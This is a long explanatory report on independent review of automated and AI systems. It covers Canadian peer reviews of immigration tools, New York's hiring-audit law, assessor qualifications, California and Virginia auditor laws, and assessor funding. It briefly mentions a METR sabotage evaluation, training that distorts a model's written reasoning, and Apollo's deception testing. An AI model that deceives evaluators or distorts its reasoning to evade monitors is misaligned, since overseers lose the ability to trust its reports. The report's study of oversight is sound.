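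The final report separates major from minor issues. A major issue is a significant concern about the project's validity or quality, and often requires substantial changes before launch. A minor issue might call for a better metric or a clearer explanation. At levels 2 and 3, several reviewers combine their work into a single report. Only level 4 requires at least two independent reports, which ensures that readers can see whether experts working separately reached different conclusions.

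In the Government of Canada's *Peer Review Report Template*, the department completes the background section, though not the findings. The background section describes the service, the affected clients and the system's role in the decision. A careful reviewer would check that description as closely as the test results, because a model that is harmless when it helps with filing can be dangerous when it controls who receives a service.

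### Who decides

The department responds to the report by saying what it will change, or why it won't accept a recommendation. Both documents then go to the Assistant Deputy Minister responsible for the programme that will use the system, who considers them before launch. The reviewers have no vote and can't stop the system, even if they find a major issue.

The department then publishes the review before launch. If it can justify doing so on grounds of security, privacy or intellectual property, it may instead publish a plain-language summary, which it writes in consultation with the reviewer. The guide encourages but doesn't require the department to publish its response too. These rules still give the public more than most frontier engagements do. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's May review altogether, while a Canadian department has to publish at least a summary.

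Under the directive, the Assistant Deputy Minister (or another person named by the Deputy Head) is responsible for getting the review done. The same official runs the programme that is meant to benefit from automation and receives the reviewers' criticism of it, which is a reason to worry about how hard the official will look for problems. But unlike any outside reviewer, the official has lawful authority over the programme and answers to superiors for what happens in it. Applicants can also challenge individual decisions, and the department has to tell them how.

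The 2023 version of the directive required no specific approval to operate a system at levels 1 and 2. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed requiring the Assistant Deputy Minister to approve these systems explicitly. The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

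The fourth review also proposed that the government define some uses as unacceptable, such as police action against a person based only on a predicted probability of crime. A ban of this kind is decided before any technical review, so a police department couldn't use the prediction that way no matter how accurate it was.

### Two reviews at the immigration department

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the immigration department, had published seven of these assessments by December 2023. One was for a tool that sorts applications for visitor records, which allow visitors to extend their stay in Canada. IRCC (2022) announced the tool in October 2022 and said that the tool never refuses an application or recommends refusal.

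The tool does make part of the decision, however. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, it approves eligibility in the most routine cases, and officers assess the eligibility of everyone else. In every case, an officer does the security and criminal checks and makes the final decision. Some of the tool's rules came from officers and others from machine learning on past IRCC files, so a reviewer would want to know whether the past decisions were fair. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), an answer to a parliamentary question, lists the tool at level 2, which calls for review by one expert.

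Shared Services Canada, the federal department that runs much of the government's computing, reviewed the tool for IRCC. The page for IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* of the tool includes the review's executive summary. When IRCC published the assessment, the directive did not yet require departments to release anything about their peer reviews.

A year later, IRCC had Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, review a similar tool for work permits under International Experience Canada, a programme for young people from partner countries. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* describes the review. Like the earlier tool, this one approves eligibility in routine cases and leaves the final decision to an officer, but it uses no AI and applies fixed criteria that officers already used.

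#### What the reviewers examined

The foreign ministry's data science team worked from IRCC's documents, which included the impact assessment, the plan for monitoring the tool after launch, an analysis of how the tool might affect different groups of people, and descriptions of its purpose, inputs, rules and outputs. The team felt confident that it understood the tool from these documents.

The review raised no significant concerns. It found that the tool sorted applications but did not itself accept or reject them, was highly accurate and easy to interpret, and had gone through thorough legal, regulatory and ethical vetting.

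Some of these findings have stronger evidence than others. The finding that the system is easy to interpret is credible, because reading a system's fixed rules is a good way to learn what it does. Accuracy is harder to establish from documents, and the published summary gives no error rate and describes no test by the reviewers. The finding about ethical vetting seems to mean that other people had done the vetting and the data scientists were satisfied with the paperwork.

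#### What IRCC changed

The reviewers recommended that IRCC say more clearly who would monitor the tool after launch and respond to concerns. They also recommended that it explain how it would train officers to avoid automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a tool's output. An officer who knows that the tool has approved someone's eligibility might be less strict in the remaining checks.

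IRCC revised its monitoring plan in response to the first recommendation. Staff would fully assess a random sample of applications by hand twice a week. An analytics team would produce statistics every week, possibly less often after three months, and a named branch would propose measures against any risks.

IRCC's answer to the second was weaker. It mostly described existing training and pointed out that its user manual left out the rules by which the tool sorts applications. But the reviewers were worried about officers knowing the tool's *result*, and an officer can defer to a result without knowing the rule behind it. The random sample is the better safeguard because it lets IRCC see where careful human assessments disagree with the automated ones.

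The tool launched on 7 November 2023, and the Open Government Portal, the government's public catalogue, lists the same release date for the tool's assessment. When an assessment is published this late, people can find out how a department justified a system, but they have no time to object before the system affects anyone.

### When the reviewer is another department

In both cases, the outside expert was part of the same government. The guide allows this, since it recommends a reviewer from outside the department, or at least one with no close connection to the business area and no part in the project.

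Public servants who act as reviewers may already have a security clearance and know the law that governs administrative decisions. They have no product to sell to the department and, unlike a consultancy, don't depend on winning the next contract. For a moderate-impact tool that follows fixed rules, a competent team from another ministry may well be enough to catch unclear responsibilities or a missing safeguard.

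One weakness is that both departments serve the same government and may share its view of what counts as a good result. A civil servant may find it awkward to report that a colleague's flagship project discriminates. Departments also need each other as reviewers, and the guide warns that two departments reviewing each other's work could look biased. Shared Services Canada also supplies email, data centres and networks to many of the departments it might review.

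At level 4, the 2023 directive narrowed the choice of government reviewers to experts from the National Research Council, Statistics Canada and the Communications Security Establishment, which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity. These bodies have more technical expertise, but they are still federal, so a department with a very high-impact system could choose two of them and never consult anyone outside the government.

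The reviewers' background matters as well as their employer. A data science team is well placed to notice a vague monitoring plan, but it has no special ability to notice that a seemingly neutral requirement is hard for some applicants to meet. The applicants themselves are most likely to notice that. The guide recommends including affected groups in consultations on the review "where possible". The International Experience Canada summary mentions no such consultation, though it predates the guide.

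### What the first rule left out

For its first few years, the directive required a review without saying when it had to happen or whether anyone could read it. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, who all worked on AI policy at the Secretariat, identified both gaps. They argued that people affected by a system had only the project team's account of it, and would benefit from seeing whether an outsider agreed. They also thought a review was most useful before launch, together with the impact assessment, but the old wording let a department commission one after the system was in use.

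They found a similar problem with the impact assessments. Departments had published only five, some of them after launch. The paper suggested several explanations: the directive applied only to systems developed or bought since April 2020, the pandemic had diverted staff, and many institutions may not have known about the rule. The Secretariat had not disciplined anyone under the directive.

Confidentiality was the main obstacle to publishing reviews, because reviewers may have to sign non-disclosure agreements to see a vendor's code. Bitar and colleagues therefore proposed a compulsory summary. The 2023 directive required departments to publish either the review or a summary before launch.

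After that change, a department could still skip the expert review by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. In 2024, the Secretariat proposed removing this option because a journal's referees were unlikely to cover the same breadth of technical and ethical questions. For example, referees might approve a paper on a clever method for sorting applicants without asking how a rejected applicant could appeal.

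The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 impact assessments that Canadian agencies had published by August 2024. The government's catalogue doesn't reliably show how many came with a peer review. Some entries have the keyword "Peer Review", including those for visitor records and for facial recognition in the passport programme. The entry for a tool for post-graduation work permits lacks the keyword, but that doesn't prove there was no review.

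Published reviews don't always meet the directive's requirements, either. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for its tool that sorts overseas visa applications comes with a review that the National Research Council wrote in 2018, before the directive existed. IRCC acknowledges that this review doesn't cover everything the directive requires.

Publication may also do little for the people affected, because a review of a whole system can't explain what happened to any one application. Researchers at the University of Toronto compared IRCC's assessment of the visa tool with thousands of posts in online immigration forums, as reported in New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. The official documents emphasised safeguards and human oversight, while applicants were comparing bank balances and processing times to guess why officers had handled their files as they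 had.

### New York City's narrower audit

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers to have automated hiring and promotion tools audited for bias. According to Bitar and colleagues, employers must also tell candidates about the automation and let them request another selection process. Violations can bring civil penalties.

Canada's reviewers examine many aspects of a system, while New York's auditors mainly calculate impact ratios. An independent auditor divides the rate at which a tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.6. A ratio below 0.8 is often a warning sign in American discrimination cases. The audit doesn't have to cover age, disability or whether the tool can identify good employees. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish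 a summary of the results, but not to stop using a tool that does badly.

The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators take the position of a job applicant and check whether 391 employers complied. The students found 13 of the required notices to candidates and 18 audit reports, so at most about one employer in twenty had posted an audit that the students could find.

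The rest didn't necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if its score is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or can overrule a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters weigh the score equally with an interview can conclude that it needs no audit. The employer makes this judgement itself and doesn't have to publish it, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

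The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8. This may be because most hiring tools are fair by this measure, but an employer that expects a bad result also has a good reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to its tool. The published audits would then look reassuring even if hiring tools in general were unfair.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners. They similarly found that the law did not define the tools or an independent auditor clearly enough, so employers, vendors and auditors worked out for themselves what the law meant in practice.

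The law was also weakly enforced. The city department responsible reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but candidates can't complain about a tool they don't know was used. Those who did complain might not have reached the department, since three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place.

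Canada's directive has a wider scope than New York's test. It covers a system that only sorts files, presents information or produces a score, even if a human always makes the final decision. Under a test like New York's, IRCC could have argued that its tools only assist officers. That argument is the main way to avoid New York's test, but it doesn't exempt a department from Canada's assessment, and both IRCC tools went to peer review.

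Canadian departments still decide for themselves whether a system is in scope, and then score their own answers. In the 2019–20 fiscal year, Shared Services Canada counted more than 300 AI projects across the federal government. Many were experiments or had nothing to do with decisions about people, so the small number of published assessments doesn't prove widespread evasion. But a missing assessment is as hard to interpret as a missing audit in New York. The Secretariat's 2024 proposals would have required each responsible official to send it a signed summary of compliance before launch. This would have helped the Secretariat check departments that follow the procedure, but a department that wrongly thought it was exempt would have had no reason to send a summary.

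## Who qualifies as an assessor?

Canada's guide normally calls for peer reviewers with five years of relevant experience, but it doesn't specify the field. A review can require expertise in at least four areas: machine learning, the field where harm might occur, assurance (checking claims against evidence), and the setting where people use the system. Hardly anyone has all four. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) gives a similar list, adds law and ethics, and concludes that teams will have to do the work.

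### What each kind of expert would catch

Suppose a health service offers a chatbot to patients at home. They describe their symptoms, and it tells them whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or wait.

A machine learning specialist might find that the chatbot drops its advice to call an ambulance as soon as a patient insists they are fine. The specialist might also discover that the developer's test questions were in the training data, so a high score partly reflects memorization. But the specialist could read a fluent, wrong answer about chest pain without noticing the error.

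An emergency doctor assessing a medical chatbot would know that a heart attack can feel like nausea and an aching jaw, and would check whether the chatbot mistakes these symptoms for indigestion. The doctor might not think to ask whether patients get the same version of the model that the developer tested.

An assessor trained in assurance would check whether any conversations are missing from a medical chatbot's test results and find out who reads patients' complaints. The test records and the complaints process could both be in order while the chatbot gave dangerous advice, because a company can keep flawless records of a test that was the wrong one to run.

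Patients and the nurses who answer their calls know that some people write on behalf of a confused parent or leave out how much they drink. They may also know that the chatbot is sending people to a clinic that closes at five. A doctor who tests it with neatly written cases could miss all of this. But patients are unlikely to spot an error that occurs in one conversation in ten thousand, or to learn that the advice they followed was wrong.

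Assessing frontier models requires specialists in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Even METR lacked both in May, so it did not closely examine one step of Anthropic's argument.

Brundage and colleagues would fill such gaps with subcontractors, while a lead auditor takes responsibility for the whole audit. They recognise that the lead could become a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

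### The accountants' case

Accountants and other assurance professionals argue that their skill matters as much as technical knowledge. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people might attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and evidence. Desai thinks a review needs both, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Desai also criticises the White House accord for not defining who is qualified. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business if developers accepted the argument.

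The argument still has some support. A good financial auditor could have found two of the faults in Anthropic's staff survey, the miscounted answer and the one-sided follow-up, without knowing how a language model works.

METR's record also suggests that technical skill isn't enough. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a hostile blog post about one of METR's job advertisements, discusses two security lapses that METR had disclosed. In one, somebody stole an access key and used about $600,000 of METR's computing credits over three weeks before anyone noticed. In the other, a bug in a public website exposed unpublished evaluation data until a stranger reported it. Assurance firms routinely check for this kind of weakness, and METR handles confidential material from several competing developers.

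But assurance skill is most useful when there is a settled standard to check against. In the sabotage pilot, METR asked about pressure on the model's written reasoning, which required knowing how training can distort that reasoning. A general checklist of company controls wouldn't have included the question.

Some products combine the two skills. Desai describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It pairs a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents, which the assessors repeat every quarter. This approach seems well suited to ordinary business products, whose likely failures are fairly well known. Its suitability for a frontier model is less clear, because researchers are still learning to measure such a model's dangers.

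### Mirroring the development team

Maurice Chiodo, a University of Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants audit teams to have far more technical expertise than most do. He argues that every role on the development team should have a counterpart on the audit team, because a team can't audit a job that none of its members has done (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

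It makes sense to choose assessors who have done the job they are assessing, because they know where people cut corners. Someone who has prepared training data will know to ask what the developer left out. Making this a strict requirement would go too far, though, because an experienced engineer can examine the work of several related roles, and a reviewer can often find a flaw in an experiment without being able to run it.

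An assessment team that mirrors the developer's also shares its blind spots. If the company behind the health chatbot never employed a nurse, the assessment team wouldn't include one either, and nobody would ask about people who write on behalf of their parents.

### The shortage

Even a looser version of Chiodo's rule would be hard to follow, because there are so few people to recruit. METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said that METR could raise the money to grow many times larger but could not find the people. Weeks later, by Ottenheimer's account, METR advertised a computer forensics job at up to $578,583.

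Demand is growing too. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes a Massachusetts bill that would require annual compliance audits and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. As a rough guide to the labour involved, METR's autumn study at Anthropic took some 27 person-weeks to address one question. Three such studies a year at each of four developers would occupy about seven people full-time. Covering four kinds of risk in the same depth would take nearly thirty people, or about four fifths of METR's staff in August.

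Repeat studies should go faster, so these numbers don't make the Massachusetts plan impossible. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, told Irwin that the challenge could be overcome but would take a concerted effort. But the estimate leaves out the annual compliance audits and is based on small teams. A team that matched a frontier developer role for role would be much larger.

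Many people with the right skills gained them at the companies they would now assess. Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI until 2022. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between developers and auditors. These periods would reduce conflicts of interest, but would also keep out some people with the most current knowledge and might make auditing a less attractive career.

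California's legislators faced this trade-off in AB 1405, a law on AI auditors. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version, published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only forbids them to seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. The law is stricter about people coming from the company, who can't audit work in which they had a material part during the previous 12 months.

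Brundage and colleagues suggest giving academics extra training, since many researchers and graduate students already have much of the technical skill and could use the income. They also worry that a small auditor might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems because a single lawsuit could cost far more than the fee, so they propose limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith.

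Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, told Irwin that they were drafting a bill to have the government do some of the auditing until there were enough private auditing bodies. That may help in the short run, but the government would be recruiting from the same small group of people, usually at lower pay.

### Ways to certify competence

A minimum number of years of experience is easy to check but works poorly as a requirement in a young field. As of December 2026, ChatGPT has existed for only about four years. Someone who has spent the past two years testing frontier agents may know more about them than someone with a decade in software quality.

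Accreditation tests competence more directly. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity. People without a certificate could still take part in limited roles. But examiners need a settled body of knowledge to test, and much of what an assessor of frontier systems needs to know could be out of date within a year.

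A public register shows who is in business and gives people somewhere to complain, but registration doesn't have to involve a test of competence. A licensing requirement can exclude incompetent assessors. But if the state sets a high standard while qualified people are scarce, it could also leave too few assessors to do the audits the law requires.

Reviews of frontier models currently depend mostly on the assessor's reputation. METR publishes a conflict of interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove, and readers can judge its past reports. But an assessor can get credit for more than it has done. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had done informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, without the access needed for a proper evaluation.

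Reputation is an even weaker guide when assessors don't publish their methods. *AI auditing* (2024) examined ORCAA, Eticas and BABL AI, three consultancies that had worked on prominent audits, and found little public information about their methods.

### California and Virginia

In 2026, California enacted two laws about AI assessors, and Virginia enacted one that orders a study.

| | AB 1405 (California) | SB 813 (California) | HB 797 (Virginia) |
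|---|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A register of AI auditors | A state designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs) | A study |
| Who needs it | Anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" audit | Nobody; auditors may apply | Nobody |
| Supervisor | Government Operations Agency, with the Board of Accountancy for accountants | Government Operations Agency | None |
| Key date | Register opens, and unregistered audits become illegal, by 1 January 2029 | Agency sets its criteria by 1 January 2028 | Report due by 1 November 2026 |

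#### The register

AB 1405 applies to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. That would probably include a check on whether a developer follows legally required safety procedures, but probably not METR's reviews of whether a risk is really "very low".

Any person, partnership or corporation that assesses AI for someone else can register. Registration requires no exam or minimum experience. Registrants pay a fee and give their contact details, their certifications, the California laws under which they audit, and a description of their services in at most 500 words. They must also submit a standard operating procedure that names the standards they apply and the basis for any claims that their methods are accurate. Auditors may redact trade secrets, but the agency publishes the rest, along with a notice that registration is not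 an endorsement. The public would learn more from these disclosures than *AI auditing* could report about the three consultancies.

The people assigned to an audit must "collectively possess" the skills it needs, including any specialised expertise. This is sensible because nobody has every skill, but the auditor is the first to judge whether its own team is good enough. The agency could make the rule stricter by adopting further standards of competence.

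Licensed accountants are the only professionals whom the law deems to meet its requirements on independence and competence if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards include a duty of professional competence, so an accountant shouldn't accept work the firm isn't competent to do. Still, someone can hold an accounting licence without knowing much about AI.

#### The designation

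SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the California State Senate. The enacted text, published in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires an auditor applying to become an IVO to show its qualifications and describe the benchmarks and methods it would use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess AI risks, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO must report each year on its methods and any relevant changes to its funding or governance.

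The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These must cover misleading statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses, among other things. Security failures like METR's could therefore count against an IVO.

No developer has to hire an IVO. Auditors can work without the designation, which involves a real test of competence. They must be on the register to do covered audits, but they can join it without being tested. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* therefore goes too far when it describes the two California laws as creating a "state licensing process".

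An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, including advanced safety standards that went beyond legal compliance, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law drops the commission and mainly sets out how the state will judge assessors.

#### Virginia's study

As introduced, Virginia's HB 797 would have let organisations apply to the state's information technology agency for a licence to act as an IVO, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The enacted text, in Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), only tells the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The commission has to consider whether levels of risk can be measured and what the framework would cost. It has to examine licensing only if it recommends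 a framework. Starting with measurement makes sense, because a licence to verify safety means little if nobody can measure risk reliably.

### Who checks the assessors?

Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate an auditor after somebody reports a violation. It can then remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General, but it first has to give the auditor a chance to fix or contest the problem. If the auditor is an accountant, the Board of Accountancy investigates instead.

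Relying on complaints has the same weakness here as in New York. AB 1405 partly addresses this by protecting auditors' employees who report violations, since they are most likely to know that an audit was careless. But the law doesn't require the agency to inspect any audits on its own initiative.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It would set standards for auditors, accredit them, and inspect their work. It could also fine them or withdraw their accreditation. It would be a private nonprofit, so it could pay more than the government does, but the government would have final approval of its standards. To prevent capture, its board would include many people from outside both the AI and the auditing industries, and several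 governments could appoint members.

Some of the people who proposed this body work for organisations it would oversee, including METR and Apollo Research. They deserve credit for asking to be supervised, but established assessors might also benefit from entry rules that newcomers find hard to meet.

A body that oversees auditors might need fewer of the scarce technical experts than the auditors do. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) compared public bodies in several industries. Technical specialists make up more than 70% of audit teams at the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses complex products itself, while public bodies that supervise private auditors can rely more on generalists.

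Generalists can find out whether an auditor kept proper records and disclosed its interests, but they will find it much harder to tell whether it asked the right technical questions. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which would be a much better test. But this requires a second qualified team, and there are hardly enough qualified people for the first. Until that changes, an overseer will probably be better at catching dishonest or careless assessors than honest ones who have missed something.

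### Affected people as experts

SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The agency is to consult consumer, labour and civil society groups only "as appropriate", so the people who live with these systems are not guaranteed representation in the discussion.

Including affected people is useful because they know things the other experts don't. In the chatbot example, patients know what people are too embarrassed to type and which instructions they will ignore. A reviewer could ask patients to write some of the test cases, pay them as it pays the doctor, and let them comment on the findings before publication. Some philosophers of science argue for a much wider role, but wanting accurate results is reason enough to do this much.

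A few patients can't represent all patients, but that isn't a good reason to leave them out, since one doctor can't represent all of medicine either. Those who volunteer may be healthier or more confident than the rest, and an organised patients' group may have its own agenda. These are good reasons to recruit widely and to test what patients report, as a reviewer should with any expert.

The greater danger is that a developer will treat patients' advice as consent. A patient who helps write test cases contributes knowledge but has not accepted the remaining risk on behalf of every other patient.

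## Who pays the assessors, and does it change what they find?

A well-qualified assessor may still have reasons to go easy on the company it assesses, most obviously if that company pays it. But METR, which has done most of the published reviews of frontier models, takes no fees from developers, so anyone worried about its independence has to look at what else it needs from them.

### Where the money comes from

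Some developers pay their assessors directly. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would place evaluators inside the company to attack its models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will fund the work itself, although it thinks the money should come from a shared pool or from government funding, neither of which exists yet.

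Developers also give assessors free use of their models. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses a large number of free tokens, the units of text that developers normally charge for. The tokens OpenAI supplied for the Hugging Face investigation alone were worth roughly $400,000. METR's founder, Barnes, writes in *quick takes* that several developers provide free access for research even when METR isn't evaluating anything for them.

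METR gets most of its funding from donations. It also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Governments fund their own institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart in the Commerce Department.

Insurers have a different interest from other funders, because they lose money if an assessor misses a danger that later leads to a claim. But an insurer has little reason to pay for research on a catastrophe that it doesn't cover, or one so large that it couldn't pay the claims.

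AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, draws on several of these sources. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, co-founded it to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. AVERI is mainly a think tank that works on standards, including a proposed scale of assurance levels, builds tools for auditors and argues for policies that would increase demand for audits. It also plans a few pilot audits. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists its donors, who include charitable funds, individual investors, the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC, which certifies AI agents), and several former and non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. No donor provides most of the money. Five developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have offered free use of their models.

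AIUC would benefit if audits became universal, so its donation might make AVERI too enthusiastic about auditing in general, but it gives AVERI no obvious reason to favour any particular developer.

### Who funds the evaluations in system cards

The 2026 mapping study *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* gives the broadest account of evaluation funding. It traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Developers carried out 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders carried out the other 166 or so, roughly two per system card. The same few outside organisations appear on the cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate.

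Assessors' funding comes largely from a small set of charities, companies and governments. It is significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders and assessors were matched at random. For example, METR and AVERI both list the investor Geoff Ralston as a donor.

The map covers only what developers, assessors and funders disclose. METR published its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports separately from any system card, so a count based on system cards would miss them. A count also gives an afternoon's test the same weight as a ten-week investigation. The map shows who paid, but it can't show whether payment changed the results.

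Concentrated funding could matter even if assessors report every result honestly, because funders influence which questions assessors ask. A donor who cares most about catastrophes will probably fund tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Someone who wants to know whether a model gives worse medical advice to people who write badly may struggle to find a funder.

### The assessors' own rules

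Assessors have adopted different rules about money. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related dangers, charges developers for its work, and its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* sets conditions on those fees. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, limits how much of its revenue can come from developers, as it explains in *We are committed to transparency*. The AI Security Institute is part of the British government, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are.

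| Assessor | Stated rule or source of money | Dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| METR | No funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier companies | Free tokens and voluntary access |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees that never depend on the outcome, no side grants or investments from companies it evaluates | Developers can stop hiring it |
| FAR.AI | At most 10% of revenue from for-profit AI developers | Voluntary access |
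| AVERI | No majority donor, but accepts donations from non-executive employees of frontier companies | Donors who would gain from more auditing |
| UK AI Security Institute | Public money | The government's priorities and voluntary access |

METR is stricter than AVERI about donations from developers' employees. The difference makes sense while AVERI mostly studies auditing, but it will be harder to defend once AVERI runs pilot audits of the companies where its donors work.

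Refusing fees also has a drawback. FAR.AI charges developers market rates where practical because it doesn't want to subsidise private companies. By that reasoning, METR's donors are subsidising some of the world's richest companies.

In January 2026, Apollo announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues profit alongside a stated public mission. It also said that it was setting up a separate team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). If Apollo sold this software to a developer whose models it was evaluating, it would have another reason to keep that developer happy. The rule against side grants and investments might not prevent this, because a sale is neither a grant nor an investment.

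### The experiment in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on whether an assessor's pay affects its findings comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India.

Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to have a private audit every year. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee. The auditor measured the factory's pollution and sent a report to the regulator. If the factory didn't like the report, it could hire a different auditor the next year.

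This system worked badly. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as you would expect if they were choosing numbers that would pass.

The researchers took 473 factories and randomly chose about half for a new system with four main changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory couldn't shop around.
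2. Auditors received their pay from a central pool instead of from the factory.
3. The fee was fixed, and high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
4. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so neither a lack of skill nor a few unusually dishonest firms can explain the false reports.

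Average pollution from the factories also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the fall at the factories that had polluted most. These factories had reason to believe that an honest report would reach a regulator that could close them.

#### What carries over to AI

The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. This matters for AI because some of the changes are much easier to copy than others.

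A central pool and a fixed fee would be simple to copy. Developers could pay the same amount as now, but to a third party that passes it on to the assessors.

Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where many auditors could do roughly the same job. If only three organisations can assess a model's ability to help with biological weapons, and one has just worked for the developer, the lottery would be between the other two. Even a lottery between two would stop the developer from picking the one it expected to be more lenient.

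A second team could check an assessor's test results by running the same tasks on the same model and comparing scores. Repeating the work is much less informative when the assessor's conclusion is a judgement, such as METR's view that a risk is "very low", because two competent teams could honestly disagree and no measurement can settle which is right. It might help to slip simulated cases into evaluators' routine work without telling them which ones are simulated, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests. An overseer could give an assessor a safety argument with a known flaw and see whether the assessor reports it.

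The size of the effect in Gujarat probably doesn't carry over to AI. Gujarat's auditors misreported pollution readings on a huge scale, and nobody has shown anything similar among assessors of frontier models. METR has published criticism of Anthropic's evidence several times and, in November, partly disagreed with its conclusion. But the Gujarat researchers found the false reports by measuring the pollution again. Nobody has repeated METR's reviews with the same access, so the lack of evidence for bias is only mildly reassuring.

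### What an assessor stands to lose

A developer can influence an assessor through the fee, the prospect of more work, control over access, or friendships between their staff. These need different remedies, so a rule that deals with one may not reduce the others.

A fee biases an assessment least when the assessor is paid whatever the result. Apollo's ban on pay that depends on the outcome removes the most direct incentive to change the findings.

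However, none of Apollo's rules stops a disappointed developer from hiring another assessor. Gujarat's auditors had the same worry about losing next year's contract. FAR.AI's 10% cap addresses this better, because the organisation could lose every developer as a customer and still keep at least 90% of its revenue.

A cap doesn't help much with a company like Accenture, which has annual revenue of tens of billions of dollars and could easily stay below 10% while still having a strong interest in Anthropic's success. According to Stanciuc, Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before it became an evaluator. An adverse finding about Claude could embarrass Accenture in front of its own clients. Accenture doesn't appear to fully meet the independence criteria Anthropic set out in October, which say that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company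 they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

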